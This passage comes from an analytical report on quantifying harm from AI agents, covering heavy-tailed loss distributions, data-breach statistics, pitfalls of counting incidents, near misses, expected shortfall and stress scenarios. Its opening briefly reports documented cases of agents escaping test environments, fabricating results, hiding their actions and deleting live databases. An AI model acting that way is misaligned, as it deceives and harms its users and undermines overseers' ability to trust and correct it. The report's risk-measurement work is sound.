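The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions. In some cases, agents escaped from test environments, fabricated results or tried to hide what they had done. These cases show that agents sometimes misbehave seriously, but a list of cases gives no rate, so it can't show whether agents misbehave more or less often when the stakes are high.

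Few of Anthropic's testers refused a clearly dangerous command, so people's caution has limits too. Mythos Preview acted recklessly less often than earlier models, but its reckless actions were more dramatic. This also suggests that caution in routine work doesn't always extend to dangerous work.

OpenAI's comparison of GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't show whether either model is more careful when more is at stake. A direct test would measure one model's misbehaviour rates separately for routine and dangerous actions, under the same conditions. Researchers would have to class the actions before the test, based on what each could affect, because classing actions as dangerous only after something went wrong would guarantee a high failure rate among them.

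Suppose the careful agent in the example is also attacked on 10 of its 10,000 dangerous actions, and half of the attacks succeed. Ordinary mistakes still cost about $100,000, but the five successful attacks add $500,000. The total of $600,000 is less than the $1 million expected from an agent that is neither careful nor attacked, but attacks cause five-sixths of it. Making the agent even more careful about its own mistakes would save at most another $100,000. To reduce the harm further, the owner would have to make attacks less likely to succeed or limit what a successful one can do.

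## Heavy-tailed harm and whether AI agents produce it

In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation, one episode in a thousand lost at least 210 times the average. Whether real agents cause losses like that depends on how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger. For some kinds of harm, very large losses are so rare that they hardly affect the total, while for others a few events cause most of it.

### What a heavy tail is

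The tallest person on record was less than twice as tall as the average adult, so adding that person to a room of 1,000 people would hardly change the average height. But if 1,000 people own $100,000 each and someone with $100 billion joins them, their average wealth rises to about $100 million.

A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if extreme values are far more likely than under a bell curve or an exponential distribution, so that a few of them can dominate the total. The standard model is the Pareto law, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. If *m* is the smallest loss that counts, the chance that a loss *X* is greater than *x* is

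P(X > x) = (m/x)^α

The number α is the tail index. When α is 2, losses above a given size become 100 times rarer each time that size grows tenfold. When α is 1 they become ten times rarer, and when α is 0.5 only about three times rarer. A lower α means a heavier tail.

The table shows what this does to losses of at least $1,000.

| Tail index α | Median loss | Average loss | Chance that a loss exceeds $1 million | Share of total harm from the worst 1% of events |
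|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $1,260 | $1,500 | 1 in a billion | 5% |
| 1.5 | $1,590 | $3,000 | about 1 in 32,000 | 22% |
| 1.1 | $1,880 | $11,000 | about 1 in 2,000 | 66% |

The median loss barely changes, but the worst 1% of events go from a small part of the total to most of it. Their share follows from two facts about the Pareto law. The worst 1% of losses start at *m* × 100^(1/α), and the average of all losses above any point is α/(α − 1) times that point. Dividing the harm from the worst 1% by the total gives

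share of the worst 1% = 0.01^(1 − 1/α)

This works only when α is above 1, because otherwise the average loss is infinite. Losses can be grouped into bands of $1,000 to $10,000, $10,000 to $100,000 and so on. When α is 1, losses in each band are ten times as large as in the band before but a tenth as common. Each band therefore adds the same amount to the average, about $2,300, and the bands continue without limit. When α is below 1, each band adds more than the one before. The variance, a measure of spread, depends on the squares of the losses, so it is infinite whenever α is 2 or less.

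Every real loss is finite, but if α is 1 or less over the range of observed losses, the average recorded loss tends to keep rising as people record more losses.

### Large maximums and changing tails

A distribution can have a very large maximum without a heavy tail. Suppose an agent can pay up to $1 million, and its wrong payments are spread evenly between zero and that limit. The largest 1% of these payments cause only about 2% of the total loss. Broader permissions therefore don't by themselves show that the tail is heavy.

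A tail *gets heavier* when α falls over time. The largest loss on record can grow even if α stays the same, because more incidents have happened. With ten times as many incidents, the largest loss is typically 10^(1/α) times as large, or 4.6 times when α is 1.5.

Trout and colleagues call the growing AI lawsuits described earlier "signs of thickening tails". By their count, public incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, so there were about four times as many in 2025 as in 2023. If the tail stayed the same, with α at 1.5, that increase alone would typically make the largest loss 2.5 times as large. This explains only a small part of the jump in the lawsuits they cite, but a test for a heavier tail would have to estimate α in each period from all the large losses, not from a few chosen cases.

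### Data breaches

Data breaches are a useful comparison because the number of stolen or exposed records measures reach. They are also well documented, since US law requires many organisations to report them.

Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, estimated a tail index of 0.7 ± 0.1 for the number of personal identities lost per event. With an index that low, the total number of identities lost grows faster than the length of the period, so doubling the period multiplies the total by about 2.7.

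Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette (2015) repeated the analysis with more data in *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy*. They combined the two largest public databases and studied 619 breaches of more than 50,000 records each, from January 2007 to April 2015. These were fewer than 10% of all the breaches, but they contained over 99% of the records.

In separate tests, they found evidence that breaches had a maximum size, that this maximum was growing and that the tail was getting heavier. In their preferred model, the maximum was about 200 million records in 2015, and they expected it to grow by half over the next five years. The tail index, which is lower for heavier tails, fell from 0.57 in 2007 to 0.37 in 2015. By then, a breach of more than 50,000 records had a 10% chance of exceeding 10 million. The number of large breaches per year hardly changed, so harm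 grew because those breaches got larger.

Breaches have a maximum size, so their average size is finite, but it can still be far above the typical size. In a simpler version of the model, with a constant index of 0.47 and a maximum of 152 million records, the average large breach exposes 3.1 million records, about 15 times the median.

The evidence that the tail grew heavier over time is weaker than the evidence that it is heavy. In the model with a fixed maximum, the downward trend in α was only modestly significant (p = 0.04). Wheatley and colleagues left out almost 40% of the recorded events because their sizes were unknown, and they estimated the maximum from the 50 largest breaches.

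Edwards and colleagues argued from similar data that the tail had not become heavier. In *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond*, Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette (2019) separated attacks by outside hackers from other breaches and found that hacks were becoming more frequent and more severe. The earlier disagreement may therefore be partly due to which breaches each group analysed together.

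Their forecast shows how uncertain totals are when the tail is this heavy. In mid-2018, they predicted that hackers would expose about 0.5 billion records in the US over the next six months, with a 5% chance of more than 7 billion, enough to double the total up to then. The actual figure was close to 0.5 billion, but one accurate median forecast is little evidence that the 5% estimate was right.

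### From records to money

The number of records exposed in a breach measures its reach, but its cost may grow more slowly than that number. Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette cite a 2014 analysis in which cost grew in proportion to the number of records raised to the power of 0.76. If that held for breaches of every size, a tail index of 0.7 for records would become 0.7/0.76, or about 0.92, for cost. Cost would have a lighter tail, but because the index would still be below 1, the average cost would be infinite unless there were a maximum. However, the analysis covered only breaches of up to 100,000 records, and the largest breaches matter most here.

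Direct estimates of the tail index α for financial losses are also low. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024), a review, reports tail indices of 0.6 to 0.7 for losses from cyber incidents. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) applies the Hill estimator, a standard method that estimates α only from how far the largest losses exceed a threshold, to losses from 2008 to 2020. The estimates were mostly below 1 in every business sector, and according to the paper, this could make cyber risk uninsurable.

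Banks' operational losses resemble the harm that a company's own agent could do, because they come from fraud, staff mistakes and failed systems. The review cites a 2004 study by Moscadelli of losses collected by the Basel Committee, an international group of banking regulators. The tail index was between 0.7 and 1.2 in eight lines of business, and below 1 in six of them. An index below 1 implies an infinite average loss. Only two of the six were significantly below 1 at the 95% level, so a finite average remained possible for the other four.

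Some losses from physical accidents are similar. The review reports an index of about 1 for a set of Belgian fire losses, 0.9 for a French insurer's marine losses and well below 1 for commercial property losses at two Lloyd's of London syndicates. In their standard model for insurers, Swiss regulators assume an index between 1 and 2 for most kinds of major damage, with 1 for some aircraft insurance. Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette compare data breaches with nuclear meltdowns and industrial disasters, which they also class as extreme risks, but their comparison doesn't include an index for those accidents.

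The review is about infinite-mean models, so it collects examples of losses whose average appears to be infinite. These examples show that many kinds of loss have very heavy tails, but not how common such tails are across all kinds of loss.

### Whether a lognormal fits as well

Other distributions can look like a Pareto law. The main alternative is the *lognormal*, in which the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve. Its average is always finite, and its tail gets thinner as losses grow, whereas a Pareto law's tail index stays the same.

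*Cyber Risk Assessment for Capital Management* (2022) fitted lognormal, Pareto and Weibull distributions to three sets of cyber losses from one industry. The lognormal did best on all three by the Akaike information criterion, a score that improves with a closer fit and worsens with extra parameters. This doesn't necessarily contradict the low Hill estimates. The comparison covered all the positive losses, including many small ones, so the lognormal could fit best overall and still misjudge the largest losses, which are the only ones the Hill estimator uses.

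Lognormal and Pareto distributions are also hard to tell apart in practice. In a lognormal where one standard deviation multiplies the loss by about 20, the tail around 100 times the median falls off like a Pareto law with an index of about 0.7. The matching index is 1.1 around 10,000 times the median and 1.6 around a million times. A Pareto law with an index of 1 or less has an infinite average, so someone with no data on losses far above 100 times the median could easily conclude that the average was infinite, when it is about 90 times the median.

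But harm can still be very concentrated under a lognormal. In this example, the worst 1% of events cause about 75% of the total harm, more than under the Pareto law with an index of 1.1. The choice between the Pareto and the lognormal affects the estimated chance of a disaster larger than any on record. It matters much less for whether a few events cause most of the harm, because both can produce that result.

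### Why agents' harm could be heavy-tailed

Three features of how people use agents could produce a heavy tail: big differences in reach, cascades and shared models.

Differences in the size of organisations may be enough to make harm heavy-tailed. Maillart and Sornette explain the index of 0.7 for data breaches partly by *Zipf's law*, a Pareto law with an index of 1, in which the number of organisations above a given size is inversely proportional to that size. Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette found that both the frequency and the size of breaches grow with the size of the organisation, measured by market value, to the power of 0.6.

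Larger organisations suffer more breaches, so the index for victims' sizes is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, lower than the index of 1 for all organisations. Breach size grows as the victim's size to the power of 0.6, so its index is 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. This is close to the 0.7 that Maillart and Sornette measured.

The same could happen with agents. If larger companies use more agents and give each one access to more data, losses could be heavy-tailed even if every agent had the same misbehaviour rate and no error spread. This source of the heavy tail would disappear if every company, however large, restricted each agent to a single customer's records, because an agent's reach would no longer grow with the size of the company.

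Cascades can also produce a heavy tail without large differences between companies. In the critical case described earlier, where each failure causes one more on average, the tail index is 0.5. Nobody has measured how close networks of real agents are to the critical case.

Agents' reliance on shared models is a less direct argument for heavy-tailed harm. Trout and colleagues write that dependence on a few providers creates "textbook conditions for heavy-tailed loss distributions". They compare a possible AI failure to the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, when a faulty software update disabled computers around the world and, by the estimates they cite, cost the US tens of billions of dollars. If a bad model update always broke every agent, though, there would be many small losses and an occasional enormous one, with nothing in between. The largest might still dominate the total, but the distribution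 would not be Pareto. For a shared model to produce a Pareto tail, the number of agents that fail together would have to vary widely from one failure to the next.

### Why the inference is uncertain

This argument rests on mechanisms and comparisons because there are too few recorded losses from agents to estimate the tail of their distribution. Most of the agent incidents described earlier have no published cost.

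The standard error of the Hill estimator is about α/√k, where α is the tail index and *k* is the number of large losses used in the estimate. If the true index is 1, estimating it to within 0.1 with 95% confidence takes about 400 large losses. In the breach data, fewer than one event in ten was large enough to use. If agents' losses were similar, researchers would need more than 4,000 incidents with known costs. Even then, they would know only that the index was between about 0.9 and 1.1, which doesn't settle whether the average loss is infinite.

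Trout and colleagues report that by the 1970s insurers were pricing the risk of nuclear accidents remarkably accurately with very little data. But nuclear plants change much more slowly than AI agents. Trout and colleagues also point out that the length of tasks agents can complete doubles roughly every four months, so last year's losses may be of little use in predicting next year's.

Another objection is that permissions limit the harm an agent can do. An agent that can spend at most $500 can't lose $5 million through its payments, so its average payment loss can't be infinite. But harm across all agents could still be heavy-tailed, because their limits may range from $50 to billions of dollars. Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette found that data breaches similarly have a maximum size and a very heavy tail below it. A cascade can also do more harm than any single agent's limit allows.

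### Heavy tails in theory

Some theoretical work appears to show that advanced AI would produce heavy-tailed harm, but the result depends on what the model assumes. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, uses a simple model with no data. An AI system has a control parameter, *a*, which could represent its computing power or the intensity of attacks on it, and which varies randomly. Below a threshold *c* the system is safe and causes no loss. Above it, the system jumps to a harmful state, and the loss grows with the distance past the threshold:

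loss ∝ (a − c)^k

For the loss to exceed some large amount *y*, the parameter has to pass the threshold by an amount proportional to y^(1/k). The tail of the loss therefore comes from the tail of the parameter. If *k* is 1 and *a* follows a Pareto law with an index of 2, so does the loss. If *a* follows a bell curve, the tail of the loss is as thin as a bell curve's. Perrier acknowledges that the tail could take several forms, and gets a heavy tail by assuming a distribution for the parameter that produces one.

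Perrier's proof also assumes that the loss becomes infinite as the parameter approaches the threshold from above. With that assumption, a Pareto tail does follow for almost any smooth distribution of *a*. But the system would then do the most harm just past the threshold and less harm further beyond it, the opposite of Perrier's worked example. The model shows one way a heavy tail could arise, but gives no evidence that real AI systems behave this way.

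Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, make a weaker assumption about the tail. They start from a *compound Poisson process*, a standard insurance model. Harmful events happen at random times at a constant average rate, and each causes a loss *Z* drawn independently from the same distribution. If *N* events happen in a period, the total loss is

X = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N

The average total is the expected number of events times the average loss. This is the expected-harm calculation with the misbehaviour rate and the exposure combined into one rate of events. The model works with many distributions for *Z*, so using it doesn't imply a heavy tail.

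In Carpenter and colleagues' simplest example, *Z* follows an exponential distribution, so the worst 1% of events cause only about 6% of the harm. Their more general version assumes that the average loss is finite and that a standard formula gives the other moments, such as the average squared loss. An uncapped Pareto law doesn't fit that assumption, because some of its moments are always infinite. They note that other researchers have used related models with more extreme losses.

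The paper mainly proposes a way to estimate losses that haven't happened yet. One team would write detailed scenarios of AI catastrophes, and insurance underwriters would estimate the probability and cost of each. They would then repeat the process with new scenarios. Carpenter and colleagues take the idea from a US government exercise that asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imagined radioactive car bomb in Atlanta.

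A team that wants to avoid what the writer Nassim Taleb calls the *Lucretius problem*, the tendency to assume that nothing worse than the worst past event can happen, could use scenarios to supply the large losses that the record of agent incidents lacks. But the shape of the tail would then depend on which disasters the team imagined, and nobody could check the estimates until such a disaster happened.

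### What experts expect

Asking experts is another way to make up for missing data. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 AI experts in three rounds between September and November 2025. After the first round, the experts could see the group's answers and reasons and revise their own. For each of 24 risks, those with relevant knowledge divided 100 points among five levels of harm, based on how likely they thought each level was over the next five years.

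The levels covered ten kinds of harm, including damage to privacy and democracy. The table shows the definitions for physical harm and financial loss. MIT FutureTech, the research group that ran the survey, published these definitions with the results.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
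| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion to over $10 trillion |

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if organisations and governments added no new measures. The highest estimate was 21.5% (95% interval 16.9% to 26.4%), for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception or cyberattack skills. That estimate fell to 12% if governments and organisations made cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, but the experts still gave all 24 risks at least a 5% chance of catastrophe.

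These answers imply that the worst outcomes account for most of the expected harm. Suppose a risk has a 10% chance of catastrophe and all the harm is financial. Even if every catastrophe cost $100 billion, the minimum under the definition, and every other outcome cost $10 billion, the maximum, catastrophes would account for more than half of the expected loss.

The survey does not measure the tail, though, because it asked about the total harm that each risk would cause across society, not how harm varies from one wrong action to the next. Many of the risks, such as the concentration of power, have little to do with agents exceeding their permissions. The ten kinds of harm are also not equivalent, and an expert who expected a catastrophe for democracy may not have expected a loss of $100 billion.

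The averages can also hide disagreement. If one expert in five were certain of a catastrophe and the other four thought it impossible, the average would be 20%, although none of them believed that. Saeri and colleagues report that the experts disagreed most about the probability of the most extreme outcomes.

The experts may also overestimate these probabilities. Saeri and colleagues note that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. Forecasting tournaments produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% for a catastrophe by 2030, but they defined catastrophe much more strictly, for example as 800 million deaths instead of 1 million. Saeri and colleagues say their results are within a factor of ten of estimates on forecasting platforms.

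The scale also affected the answers. In a trial run, the catastrophic level started at $10 billion, and the researchers raised it to $100 billion because some of the risks already cost more than $10 billion a year. They left the "severe" level ending at $10 billion, so an expert who expected a loss of $50 billion had no level to choose.

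## Why counting incidents can mislead

People often judge whether AI is becoming safer by counting recorded incidents, or incidents per use. A count relates to harm in this way:

expected total harm = expected number of incidents × mean severity

An incident count estimates the expected number of incidents, which is the misbehaviour rate times the exposure. It doesn't measure severity, so a change in the count shows a change in harm only if the mean severity is known and stays the same. When a few large losses cause most of the harm, the mean severity is much harder to estimate than the number of incidents.

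### A record without a large loss

Suppose one incident in 1,000 costs $10 million and each of the others costs $1,000. The mean cost is about $11,000 per incident, and the rare large losses account for $10,000 of it. A company that has had 500 incidents has a 61% chance (0.999⁵⁰⁰) of never having had a large one. In that case, it would estimate the mean from its own incidents at $1,000, about one-eleventh of the true figure.

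A company that has had a large loss among 500 incidents will overestimate the mean. One large loss gives an average of about $21,000, and two give about $41,000. No company can get an estimate close to $11,000 from 500 incidents. It would need 2,995 incidents for a 95% chance of at least one large loss, and about 83,000 to reduce the standard error of the average to 10% of the mean.

An accurate incident count can fall while expected harm rises. Suppose the company's incidents fall from 500 to 400 a year, while the chance that an incident costs $10 million doubles to 2 in 1,000. Expected harm rises from about $5.5 million to $8.4 million a year. But there is a 45% chance that the company has no large loss in the second year. In that case, it would record 20% fewer incidents, all of them cheap.

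### Fewer incidents with a heavier tail

The number of incidents can also fall without reducing expected harm when losses come in all sizes. Suppose a group of companies has 10,000 incidents a year, and the losses follow a Pareto law with a minimum of $1,000 and a tail index of 1.5. If the number of incidents then halves but the tail index falls to 1.2, large losses become relatively more common. The average loss doubles from $3,000 to $6,000, so expected harm stays at $30 million a year.

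| Size of loss | Yearly number before (index 1.5) | Yearly number after (index 1.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Over $1,000 (all incidents) | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Over $10,000 | 316 | 315 |
| Over $100,000 | 10 | 20 |
| Over $1 million | 0.32 | 1.26 |
| Over $10 million | 0.01 | 0.08 |

Losses over $1 million, or 1,000 times the minimum, become four times as frequent, rising from about once every three years to about five times every four years. The median loss rises only from $1,590 to $1,780, so a typical incident looks much the same as before.

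Yearly loss totals may not reveal the change either. By a standard result for sums of Pareto losses, the yearly total falls below its expected value in about two years out of three when the index is 1.5, and about five out of six when it is 1.2. In most years, the companies would therefore see half as many incidents and a total below $30 million. They could reasonably conclude that their agents had become safer, although the expected harm was the same and a ruinous loss was more likely.

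### The falling ratio of incidents to use

Trout and colleagues have made the most thorough attempt to compare AI incidents with use. Nobody publishes an AI equivalent of road deaths per mile driven, so they built indexes of incidents and use from public data for 2023 to 2025. Incidents grew by about 100% a year and use by about 350% a year, so the ratio of incidents to use fell by about 80% over the period.

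The table lists the series in each index. Each series starts at 1 in 2023, or in its first year with data, and each index is an average of its series.

| Incident index | Use index |
|---|---|
| Public reports about generative AI in the AI Incident Database, which draws on news and volunteers | Monthly users of Google's Gemini |
| OpenAI's disclosures: complaints received and content removed under EU law, and reports to a US child-protection centre | Weekly users of ChatGPT |
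| Anthropic's disclosures: banned accounts, and reports to the same centre | Daily messages to ChatGPT |
| Lawsuits involving generative AI | Tokens (pieces of text) that models processed |
| | Companies' spending on access to models, counted twice |

By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.8 and the use index 19.3. Trout and colleagues tested whether the result depended on any particular series. When they removed one series at a time, the ratio of incidents to use ended between 11% and 31% of its 2023 level. They also removed two at a time, and across all the tests the ratio fell in 44 of 45 combinations.

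The exception left out both the incident database and the lawsuits, leaving only the companies' own disclosures. The incident index then rose 146-fold and the ratio went up sharply. Trout and colleagues attribute this mainly to missing data for 2023, which is plausible because OpenAI's EU figures and Anthropic's bans both start later. But it also means that the result depends largely on the two series based on news and litigation, which reflect what journalists and lawyers choose to pursue.

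The tests show that the fall doesn't depend on the choice of series, but they don't show that the series measure harm. The series include harm that happened, misuse that a company blocked, and allegations that no court has confirmed. In 2024 OpenAI removed public links to users' shared conversations in bulk after it dropped that feature. Those removals made up over 80% of the content it took down on its own initiative that year. Trout and colleagues sensibly excluded them, but they show how one administrative decision can dominate a count.

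OpenAI was the only individual company for which Trout and colleagues could compare incidents with use, and only from 2024 to 2025. Its moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold and messages to ChatGPT grew 5.8-fold, so actions and reports per message fell by about 12%, compared with an average fall of about 56% a year in the combined index. OpenAI may have become better at detecting violations, which would hide some of the improvement. The smaller fall is still a reason not to rely on the exact figure of 80%.

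The use index is also a poor measure of exposure as defined here, because it mostly tracks people using chatbots and doesn't count agents' actions. Token counts overstate the growth in use because newer models produce long chains of reasoning before they answer.

Deaths per mile is a good measure of road safety partly because every death is a comparable harm, but an AI incident can be anything from a banned account to a death. Trout and colleagues warn that the falling ratio does not show the absolute level of risk or how losses are distributed, and they present it alongside evidence that the worst losses are growing.

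Both findings can be true. Incidents per use in 2025 were about a fifth of their 2023 level, so harm per use would still have risen if average severity had increased more than fivefold. If losses followed a Pareto law with a constant minimum, a fall in the tail index from 1.5 to 1.07 would raise the average that much. The number of incidents nearly quadrupled, so total harm rose unless average severity fell by more than about 73%. Nobody has measured average severity in either year.

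The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, the insurance firm where Trout works, did the analysis. A falling incident rate is good for its business because it suggests that insurers can cover AI agents at a profit. The firm did disclose the weaknesses of its index in detail, and outsiders could repeat most of the work because the sources are public.

### What a count can show

A recorded incident shows that a kind of failure can happen. Several similar incidents, such as deletions of live databases, suggest where to look for a common cause. A count can show whether failures of one kind are becoming rarer if the number of opportunities for failure is known and the reporting hasn't changed.

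Self-driving cars in California come close to meeting those conditions. The state requires every company that tests them on public roads to report collisions, and it records the miles driven. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) compare these records with the AI Incident Database, which contained only 75 incidents with autonomous vehicles from July 2014 to February 2025 and none in 57% of those months. Reports arrived 170 days late on average. They conclude that current reporting can't establish the exact likelihood of a harm, and propose that panels of experts use the data to judge whether a type of incident is rare, expanding or under control.

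Even a perfectly accurate rate of collisions per mile would leave out severity. A scraped bumper and a fatal crash would each count as one collision, so a company could improve its rate by preventing only scrapes.

### When a rising count isn't rising harm

A rising incident count doesn't necessarily mean rising harm. Suppose a company records 100 agent incidents in a year, each costing $10,000, for a total of $1 million. It then asks staff to report every error, even minor ones. The next year it records 80 incidents at $10,000 each and 1,920 at $50 each. The count has risen 20-fold, but the recorded harm has fallen to $896,000. Multiplying the new count by the first year's average cost would give $20 million.

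Public counts have the same problem on a larger scale. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out that such counts combine how often AI causes harm per use, how much people use it, and how likely anyone is to notice and report an incident, so an increase in any of the three can raise the count.

A search of the AI Incident Database for conversations in which chatbots encouraged US users to harm themselves, or failed to discourage them, found two entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The 2024 entries described two cases. The 2025 entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases, because some covered many people, including one based on a statement by OpenAI about its users. These harms came from text rather than an agent's actions, but counting incidents caused by agents has the same problem.

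Counting entries would give a sixfold increase, and counting cases would give at least a 5,000-fold increase. Neither is a good estimate of how much the harm grew. Many similar conversations may have taken place in 2024, before anyone published an estimate of how many there were.

Mengesha and colleagues therefore estimate harm and exposure separately and compare how fast each is growing. They call the trend "mitigating" if use is growing while harm per use is falling, and "escalating" if both are growing. They recommend not classifying the trend when experts' estimates of harm or exposure span more than a factor of 100. This method separates exposure from rate, but it separates severity only if the analyst defines the harm narrowly enough for the cases to be comparable. Trout and colleagues' index would suggest a mitigating trend on incident counts alone, but the trend in harm would be escalating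 if average severity had risen tenfold.

Many recorded incidents caused no harm. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects 487 public records of events involving AI agents from 2022 to 2026. In 336 of them a generative AI system took an action, and 81 of those (24%) involved actual harm. Most of the security disclosures and research demonstrations only showed that a failure was possible. Kumar and colleagues stress that the 24% reflects what they collected rather than the risk of using agents. If more researchers looked for weaknesses and published them, the registry would grow even if agents caused no more harm.

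Counts can also miss harm that builds up slowly. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 reported AI incidents involving children, notes that reports favour sudden, alarming events with legal consequences. Emotional dependence on a chatbot rarely produces a single event that a journalist would cover. The harm from an agent that leaks one record a second could go uncounted for the same reason.

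Recording the severity of each incident would help, but the type of scale matters. The MIT AI Incident Tracker rates incidents from 1 to 5 on each of ten kinds of harm. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026), which uses these ratings to study how harm is concentrated, treats them as ordered groups. Like the risk scores for whole agents, the ratings show only order, so multiplying the number of incidents by their average rating would not measure total harm. Counting the incidents in the top group each year would be more informative, if the raters apply the same standard every year.

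### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have done serious harm but didn't, because someone caught it, a safeguard worked or people got lucky. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that aviation, healthcare and industrial operations collect data on near misses as well as accidents. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) argues that organisations using AI should do the same, make reporting easy and protect people who raise concerns. Trout and colleagues want the US standards agency, NIST, to run a voluntary, anonymous database modelled on the one NASA runs for aviation.

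Near misses can provide evidence about large losses before any have happened. Suppose a company's agents wrongly delete a live database 20 times a year, and staff have always restored it from a backup, so the company has recorded no permanent losses. If tests show that 2% of restorations fail, the company should expect 0.4 permanent losses a year, or one every two and a half years. It would still have a 67% chance of no permanent loss in any given year.

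The estimate depends on how often the dangerous event happens, how often the last safeguard fails, and how large the loss would be if it failed. A list of losses leaves out the first two. For the PocketOS deletion, an analyst would record both the two days of disruption and the three months of data that the company nearly lost. Gabriel Weil, a contributor to the insurance report, would go further and have courts award larger punitive damages to reflect the loss that a near-catastrophe was expected to cause.

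A safeguard may fail at a different rate when it matters most. Backups that fail in 2% of ordinary restorations may fail far more often when an attacker has also tried to destroy them. Common near misses can also have different causes from rare disasters. A company that halves the number of emails its agents nearly send to the wrong person has learned little about the chance of a fraudulent bank transfer.

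A rise in near misses is also hard to interpret, because an automated check that blocks more dangerous commands will log more near misses while reducing harm. Trout and colleagues' index doesn't separate near misses from actual harm, so a rise in the index could mean either better prevention or more failures. Near misses that nobody notices also go unreported, and they may be the most dangerous kind.

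### Loss exceedance curves

A *loss exceedance curve* shows how often losses exceed each amount. The two columns of yearly numbers in the Pareto example are points on two such curves. Only the first row gives the total count, but the rows together show that small losses have become rarer and large ones more common, and a single number could not show both changes.

An analyst can draw the curve up to the largest recorded loss without assuming a distribution. If the third-largest loss in ten years was $2 million, losses of at least $2 million have happened about 0.3 times a year. Extending the curve further requires a model of the tail, such as a Pareto or lognormal distribution.

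Drawing the curve requires the date and cost of every loss above a fixed amount, and a measure of use over the same period. A threshold of $10,000 rather than zero makes the curve less sensitive to new rules about reporting small errors, although companies may still hide large losses that no customer noticed. Nobody can yet draw a reliable curve for AI agents because so few costs have been published.

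### Expected shortfall

The *99% quantile* is the loss at which the worst 1% of cases begins, and the *expected shortfall* is the average loss within that 1%.

The 99% quantile of an agent's losses can be far lower than the expected shortfall, which is the average loss across the worst 1% of tasks. If 0.9% of tasks lose $1 million each and the rest lose nothing, the quantile is zero and the expected shortfall is $900,000. If each of those losses grew to $100 million, the quantile would still be zero, but the expected shortfall would be $90 million.

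In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation of an agent handling customer accounts, the worst 1% of sessions each caused a loss of at least about $17,000 (the 99% quantile), and their average loss was about $166,000 (the expected shortfall). Those sessions accounted for about $1,660 of the $1,775 average loss per session, or about 94%. A company that looked only at the quantile would not know that 1% of sessions caused nearly all the harm.

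The choice of measure also affected whether the agent appeared safe enough. Nagaraj and Lee set a limit of $2,500 and gradually added human review and better recovery. The quantile eventually fell below the limit, but the expected shortfall never did, because the controls made irreversible transfers rarer but could not reduce the loss from those that still got through. The settings are invented, but the two measures differ in this way whenever the worst losses are both rare and irreversible.

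Expected shortfall is calculated for a particular unit, such as a session, and a per-session figure can make a large fleet look safer than it is. In the same simulation, human review alone left at least a 0.066% chance of an irreversible loss per session. Across a million sessions a year, that amounts to about 660 such losses.

Estimating expected shortfall requires either enough recorded losses to represent the worst 1% or a well-supported model of the loss distribution. In the example where one incident in 1,000 costs $10 million, the true expected shortfall is about $1 million per incident. A company with 500 incidents and no large loss would estimate it at $1,000, the same as its estimate of the mean. Expected shortfall is also infinite if the tail index is 1 or less and nothing limits the size of a loss, whereas an exceedance curve stays finite.

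### Stress scenarios

A *stress scenario* describes a severe but plausible event and what it would cost. It needs no probability, so a company can use one before it has any record of losses. Srivastava recommends reporting tail measures such as expected shortfall only where there is a defensible loss distribution, and using stress scenarios otherwise. Any system with the authority to act at scale should have at least one stress scenario, even if its expected loss is low, so that the company can test whether it could survive a severe loss.

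Suppose an agent deletes a company's live data and its backups. The company has 200 customers, each of whom loses $500 an hour while the service is down, and staff need 30 hours to rebuild it. The outage costs customers $3 million, not counting any data that staff can't recover. To estimate such a loss, the company needs to know what the agent's credentials give it access to, where the backups are, how quickly someone would notice and what an hour of downtime costs its customers. It can find out most of this from its own systems without waiting for an incident.

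Estimates from different people are comparable only if the scenario is specific. The US government's terrorism exercise, from which Carpenter and colleagues take their method, specifies the street corner, the amount of radioactive material, the wind speed and the contaminated area. Every insurer then estimates its losses from property damage, interrupted business and workers' medical costs. An equivalent for AI agents could name a model provider, the time of a faulty update and the number of hours before the provider withdrew it. Insurers could then add up their estimated losses from that failure.

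A scenario can show that a loss would bankrupt a company, but not whether the loss is likely enough to justify spending money to prevent it. The underwriters in Carpenter and colleagues' proposal would estimate that probability. They might also restrain exaggerated fears by giving a low probability to a vivid story that requires many unlikely steps.

New reporting laws may not supply the data for any of these measures. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the EU's AI Act provides for reporting serious incidents to the authorities but doesn't require anyone to combine or publish the reports. California's law, and New York's from 2027, cover only a few developers of the most advanced models and a narrow range of severe events, and they don't require the reports to be published either. If a company loses $5 million because its agent made a mistaken payment, the loss might never appear in any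 of these reports.

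## Whether limits on access can keep severity down

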